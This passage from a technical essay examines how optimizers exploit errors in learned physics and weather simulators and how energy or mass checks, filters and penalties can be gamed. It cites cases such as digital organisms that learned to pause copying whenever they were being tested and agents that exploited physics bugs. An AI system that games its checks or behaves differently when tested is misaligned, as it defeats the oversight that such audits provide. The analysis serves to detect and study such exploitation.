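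HRES, a physics-based model, loses energy faster than GraphCast, a learned one, so the figures don't cleanly separate the two kinds of model. NeuralGCM has the best figure for dry air, but Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated it with ERA5's surface pressure, so it is weak evidence about the model itself. They also could not close the water balance, because some models don't output rainfall and evaporation.

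Other learned models drift much more. STRATA, a fine-resolution model described in *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026), gained 0.51% in dry air, 4.8% in water vapour and 0.76% in energy during one 24-hour run. The extra dry air alone would raise the average surface pressure by about 5 hectopascals. In the physics model SCREAM, the same three quantities changed by 0.00%, 0.30% and −0.01% over the same period.

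Part of the drift comes from the training data. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) reports that FuXi inherited dry-air errors of about 10¹⁴ kilograms from ERA5, or 0.002% of the atmosphere's mass. A conservation scheme reduced them by 80 to 95%. *WIND* (2026) describes a model that holds the total mass of air fixed at every step of a four-year rollout. Without this constraint, the total drifts at around 200 days. A model that enforces the total will pass a check on it even if it puts the air in the wrong places.

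These checks can also miss blurring. Learned models tend to predict an average of several possible futures, which smooths out storms. Averaging two neighbouring cells doesn't change their total mass. If the winds in two equal cells blow in opposite directions at 10 metres per second, averaging keeps the total momentum at zero but removes all the kinetic energy. A check for energy gains would not detect this loss. By day ten, GraphCast retained less than half of the kinetic energy in wind patterns smaller than about 1,130 kilometres.

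Smoothing a learned model's output can improve its score on a physics check. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture physical balances* (2026), smoothing brought the model's winds closer to *geostrophic balance*, in which the pressure force cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation.

### Forecasts that an optimizer selected

These weather measurements used rollouts that had not been selected for a high score. A search for high-scoring rollouts also selects for errors that raise the score, so the rollouts it finds can have much larger errors.

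Weather researchers have come closest to studying selected rollouts, by optimizing the starting state of a forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting state at each of 732 starting times in 2020 to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the weather that followed in ERA5. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. Some of the gain could come from correcting errors in ERA5's starting states. The rest would be an exploit, in which the new starting state compensates for GraphCast's mistakes.

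Vonich and Hakim ran the same starting states in Pangu-Weather to tell these apart. Pangu-Weather benefited most on day four, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The difference may not be entirely an exploit, because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two moments in time that GraphCast uses and leaves out vertical wind. An earlier study of a single heatwave had found comparable gains in both models, so relying on that one case would have been misleading.

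Vonich and Hakim consider whether their method amounts to an adversarial attack, a small change to the input that fools a network. They argue that it doesn't, partly because an attack increases the error while their method reduces it. But exploiting a flaw in the model would also reduce the error, so this argument doesn't rule that out. They also point out that the average adjustment makes physical sense, as it strengthens the tropical circulation. However, adding it to each starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date. The optimizer also broke a state constraint by occasionally producing negative humidity, but Vonich and Hakim found that resetting those values to zero hardly changed the results.

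Vonich and Hakim (2026) added Pangu-Weather to the search in a follow-up with 36 starting dates, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. They put changes that helped only GraphCast into a small correction to its weights instead. In the first stage, 17% of the proposed changes helped both models and 45% helped only GraphCast. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days from the new starting states alone.

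| Search | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
| Both models must improve | 31% | 21% |

The second search removed most of the gain that was specific to GraphCast. But Pangu-Weather was no longer an independent test, because the search had selected changes that suited it. The search also doesn't filter out errors that the two models share, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. A third model or independent observations would be a better test of the remaining gain.

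In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) adjusted the starting state in NeuralGCM to make the 2021 heatwave in western North America as hot as possible. After 75 rounds of optimization, the heatwave was 3.7 °C more intense than the worst of 75 ordinary simulations. They suggest using conservation laws to constrain the starting state in future work, and recommend testing the optimized heatwave in a conventional weather model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2026) describes such a test for cyclones, which puts disturbances optimized in FuXi into the physics model WRF.

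Neither Vonich and Hakim nor Whittaker and Di Luca report a mass or energy budget for their optimized forecasts. Comparing the mass of dry air before and after the optimization would require only surface pressure and humidity. In the heatwave study, the optimizer changed surface pressure by at most 0.69 pascals, less than 0.001% of its average, so the starting state would almost certainly pass this check. A budget over the whole forecast would be more informative, because a model error could add energy later.

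The evidence is thinner still for robots and other machines. Bukowski and colleagues studied systems without actions, as did Bao, and Mehta and Baviskar fixed the speed of each push in advance. No planner chose the actions in any of these experiments. A motor-driven pendulum would be enough for a first test. A researcher could train a world model on it, let a planner search for the fastest swing-up, and compare the energy residuals of the chosen rollouts with those of random-action rollouts of the same length. If the chosen rollouts had much larger residual energy gains, and the real pendulum did not reproduce them, that would be direct evidence that an energy check can catch a planner exploiting a learned model.

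## Optimizing against the check itself

In the test just proposed, the energy check plays no part in the planner's search. Once such a check works, an engineer may want to build it in. A *filter* discards every trajectory whose residual exceeds the tolerance. A *penalty* subtracts the residual from the score, usually squared, so that the optimizer maximizes

simulated score − λR²,

where R is the residual and λ sets the cost of a violation. Either can improve the result of the search. But either also changes what a low residual means, because the optimizer now selects for it.

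### Why a low residual loses value

The simulator's error has a part that raises the residual and a part that does not:

simulated score = true score + visible error + invisible error.

A filter removes candidates with large errors that the check can detect. The optimizer keeps searching among the rest, where errors the check can't detect, such as wrong friction, still raise the score.

Suppose an engineer runs 100 searches without a filter and 20 end in exploits, 18 of which violate the energy balance. An audit afterwards flags those 18. Of the 82 results that pass, 2 are exploits, or 2.4%. Now suppose the engineer builds the filter into the search, so the 18 searches that would have ended in a detectable exploit continue. If half of them find a legitimate solution and half find an exploit the filter can't detect, all 100 results pass and 11 are exploits. The filter has nearly halved the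 number of exploits, but a result that passes is now more than four times as likely to be one. The audit is also useless now, because every result has already passed the same check.

This happens because the search adapts to the filter. If the engineer discards the 18 flagged results and starts new searches that don't use the residual, about 2.4% of the results that pass will still be exploits.

The argument depends on three assumptions: invisible errors exist, they raise the score, and the search can reach them. The first almost always holds for a robot, because the balance laws leave most of its motion unchecked. The second fails when the conserved quantity limits the score. If a 20-kilogram robot starts at rest and its motors supply 196 joules, it can't rise more than 1 metre without violating the energy balance, so an invisible error can't raise it any higher, provided the mass is right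 and the motor limits are realistic. Energy limits distance travelled much less tightly, because a robot on a floor with too little friction can slide too far without gaining any energy.

The third assumption can fail even in a poor simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched the integration and collision errors described earlier, his creatures evolved ways of moving that broke no physical law. His simulator presumably still had errors, but the search did not settle on them.

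### Searches that found a second loophole

Lehman and colleagues also describe a search by William Punch and a group of physicists for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary search minimized the energy the model computed. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model to prevent this, the next result had a very low energy but violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

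The published account doesn't explain why stacking the atoms scored so well, but one possible reason is the number of pairs it creates at the same point. A buckyball has 60 atoms and 90 bonds. If a model gave any two atoms at the same point the energy of an ordinary bond, 60 stacked atoms would have the energy of 1,770 bonds.

Punch's case shows that closing one loophole can lead a search to another. It is weak evidence about penalties, because the physicists changed the energy model and did not add a residual to the score. The account gives no figures and doesn't name the law involved in the second round. It also covers only two rounds, and a third patch might have worked.

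*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders at first won by running away forever, so the developers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Much later in training, the seekers learned to get over the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes, which relied on a bug in the physics. The seekers might have found this bug without the penalty, since each team kept improving against the other.

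Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs, involves no physics but is a closer match for a filter. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's fixed inputs and stop copying while it ran. When Ofria randomized the inputs, some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates during the experiment itself and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. A physics filter has the same weakness if it checks only a few standard starting positions.

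### Satisfying a law by doing nothing

In *What about gravity in video generation?*, a physics residual served directly as the training target. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, fine-tuned a video generator on clips of objects that fall, fly or slide on a ramp. Another network estimated the velocity v in each frame, and training penalized

|v_{t+1} − 2v_t + v_{t−1}|².

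This expression is zero for any constant acceleration. An object falling at g satisfies it, but so does one that hangs motionless in the air or one that has vanished.

| Training | Horizontal residual | Vertical residual | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0.00051 | 0.00114 | 0.102 |
| Penalty alone | 0.00099 | 0.00033 | 0.034 |
| Penalty and appearance term | 0.00019 | 0.00051 | 0.071 |

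The penalty alone cut the vertical residual by 71%, but largely because objects barely moved or disappeared. Comparison with the correct videos did not reveal this, because the penalty alone also reduced the error in acceleration by 24%, compared with 8% for the complete method, and improved the average of five measures by 8%.

The appearance term stopped objects from vanishing, and the complete method also improved predictions for 361 real videos of falling objects. Le and colleagues call the appearance term "mass conservation", but it compares each generated frame with a simulated video of the same scene. Someone auditing an optimized trajectory has no correct version to compare it with.

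Trivial solutions of this kind appear wherever an empty answer can pass the test. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that learn to solve a differential equation by reducing its residual at chosen points. With too few points, the network's answer collapsed to zero everywhere, which satisfies the equation. In another story that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolutionary search meant to repair a sorting program made it return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

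### A penalty that made predictions worse

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested whether a penalty on violated invariants improves a learned world model. They trained 84 networks to predict Acrobot's next state and varied the penalty's weight λ. For each network they measured the error one step ahead, the residual over a 100-step rollout, and the number of steps before the rollout's error exceeded a fixed threshold. Without the penalty, the error stayed below this threshold for 45.9 steps on average. The table compares the penalized networks with otherwise identical networks trained without the penalty.

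| Weight λ | One-step error | Residual | Change in accurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | × 1.01 | × 1.00 | −1.3 |
| 1 | × 1.57 | × 0.83 | −4.0 |
| 10 | × 7.5 | × 0.87 | −20.0 |
| 100 | × 64 | × 0.79 | −36.8 |

At the largest weight, the residual fell by 21% while the one-step error rose 64-fold. A network can therefore satisfy the invariants better and predict much worse. In the extreme case, a network that always predicts no change conserves energy exactly and keeps every link at its proper length, but is useless as a simulator.

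No optimizer chose the actions in this experiment, so the results don't show an optimizer exploiting the penalized networks. The effect of small penalties is also unclear, because at weights of 0.1 or less the number of accurate steps rose at some error thresholds and fell at others. Even at the largest weight, the residual fell by only 21%, partly because the penalty applied to single steps while the measurement covered 100.

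The residual did correlate with rollout accuracy in the 12 networks trained without a penalty on it. Its rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for one-step error on new data. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael limit the comparison to these networks because training on the residual would exaggerate the gap between the two measures.

### Penalties that helped

Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, report the opposite result for policies. Their method, PIPER, trains a network to predict the joint accelerations that follow from an action a, which is a set of motor torques. It then penalizes the policy for the squared size of

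r = M × (predicted acceleration) + b − a,

where M is the robot's inertia and b collects gravity, velocity-dependent forces and contact forces. MuJoCo supplies both.

Chandra and colleagues tested PIPER on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, with five training runs per method. Adding it to SAC, a standard learning algorithm, cut the arm's final error in reaching a target from 7.6 to 2.2 millimetres and the steps needed for 95% success from 24,250 to 13,250. In a task where the arm slides an object to a distant target, adding PIPER to another algorithm raised the success rate from 85% to 92%.

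They attribute part of the gain to preventing policies from exploiting integration errors. They measured success, final error, consistency and learning speed, all inside MuJoCo. But they report no energy balance for the finished policies, no count of exploits and no test on hardware, so the improvement could have other causes.

MuJoCo calculates the acceleration from the same M, b and a, so a perfect prediction would make r almost zero for every action, including one that exploits a faulty contact. The penalty would therefore mostly steer the policy away from actions whose effects the network predicts badly, which may well make learning smoother. But b already includes any contact force caused by a solver error, so the formula treats that force as legitimate.

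The evidence is better for a penalty aimed at a known fault. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a simulated racing car whose steering could jump between its limits without penalty, which encouraged the policy to slalom. The developers penalized this oscillation rather than all fast steering. The slaloming disappeared on a physical car, and the policy still cornered well. The developers knew the cause of the fault and could confirm the result outside the simulator, whereas a general energy penalty offers neither advantage.

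### How much a tolerance lets through

An optimizer can also exploit errors that the check does see, as long as they stay within the tolerance. Suppose a filter allows a gain of 0.05 joules in each 4-millisecond step. That looks tiny, but it amounts to

0.05 J / 0.004 s = 12.5 W,

which is enough to lift a 1-kilogram object at about 1.3 metres per second. Over a 10-second run, the object could gain 125 joules and rise 12.7 metres without failing the check at any step. With a 1-millisecond step, the same tolerance would allow 50 watts.

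A limit on the total is much stricter because ordinary errors partly cancel. If each of the 2,500 steps in the run adds or removes 0.05 joules at random, the standard deviation of the total is 0.05 × √2,500 = 2.5 joules. A limit of three standard deviations, or 7.5 joules, would pass nearly all such runs and allow a lift of only 76 centimetres. Real errors are not independent, so the engineer should calibrate the limit on ordinary trajectories, as described earlier.

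Checking the total only at the end can also miss errors that cancel out. The object could gain 20 joules, clear a 2-metre wall and then lose them through a faulty landing. The engineer should therefore limit the largest rise in the running total between any two moments. A limit on single steps still helps locate a sudden error.

A penalty has no fixed tolerance, but the optimizer can still gain from paying it. If each spurious joule adds α to the score, the net gain from R joules is αR − λR², which is largest at

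R = α/(2λ).

This is above zero for any finite λ, so a squared penalty reduces this kind of exploit without removing it. For a 20-kilogram robot scored on jump height, α is about 5.1 millimetres per joule. With λ at 0.25 millimetres per joule squared, the best trajectory creates about 10 joules and jumps 5 centimetres too high. A penalty proportional to R would remove the incentive if its coefficient were above 5.1 millimetres per joule. Both penalties also apply to ordinary drift, which tends to be larger in fast motion, so either can push the search towards slow gaits for no physical reason.

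### Checks kept out of the search

An engineer can keep some invariants out of the search and use them only to audit the result. If a search filters on energy alone, the creature described earlier that paddles against its own body would pass, because its motors supply more than enough energy. A momentum audit would detect the violation at the first stroke, since the search would not have selected for creatures that pass that audit. If the engineer had also penalized momentum violations during the search, it might have ended in an exploit that neither check detects.

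A held-out check can also use the same law at other points. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) studied neural networks that solve differential equations. For an equation describing a pattern that moves at constant speed, the network wrongly output zero over most of the region. The residual was small at the training points but large between some of them, so a test at new random points revealed the failure. Also penalizing sharp changes in the residual around each training point removed the failure. For a world model, the equivalent is to penalize the residual on some states and check it on others.

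Checking the law at new points doesn't help when the wrong answer satisfies it everywhere. A vanished object passes the constant-acceleration test in every frame, including frames not used in training. Detecting the error requires measuring a different quantity, such as the number of objects or the average speed.

Held-out checks also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose an exploit has a 5% chance of passing the audit. If the engineer changes the settings and repeats the search whenever a result fails, the chance that at least one of 20 independent exploits passes is 64%. The engineer is then selecting for exploits that pass the audit, even though no program optimized against it. Recording every attempt and keeping one check unused until the final design helps. However, there are few laws to hold back, and some overlap. A penalty on energy violations may also remove most of the momentum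 violations, so passing a momentum audit afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems.

When an audit finds an exploit, repairing its cause is usually better than penalizing the symptom. Zhou and colleagues tried both on the false contacts that threw objects out of containers. Limiting the separation speed throughout new episodes suppressed the throws but interfered with normal handling. HyVLA's success rate on the five container tasks fell from 90% to 78%, and on one of them from 95% to 45%. Changing the faulty constant in the collision code, as described earlier, removed the throws and raised LingBot-VA's success rate.

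The selection argument still partly applies to repairs. If the engineer fixes only the errors that a check reveals, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones it can't detect, as may have happened in Punch's carbon search. But a repair, unlike a penalty, removes the error from the simulator for every later search. The engineer can also leave the residual out of the score when rerunning the search, so a new violation of the same law will still show up in the audit.
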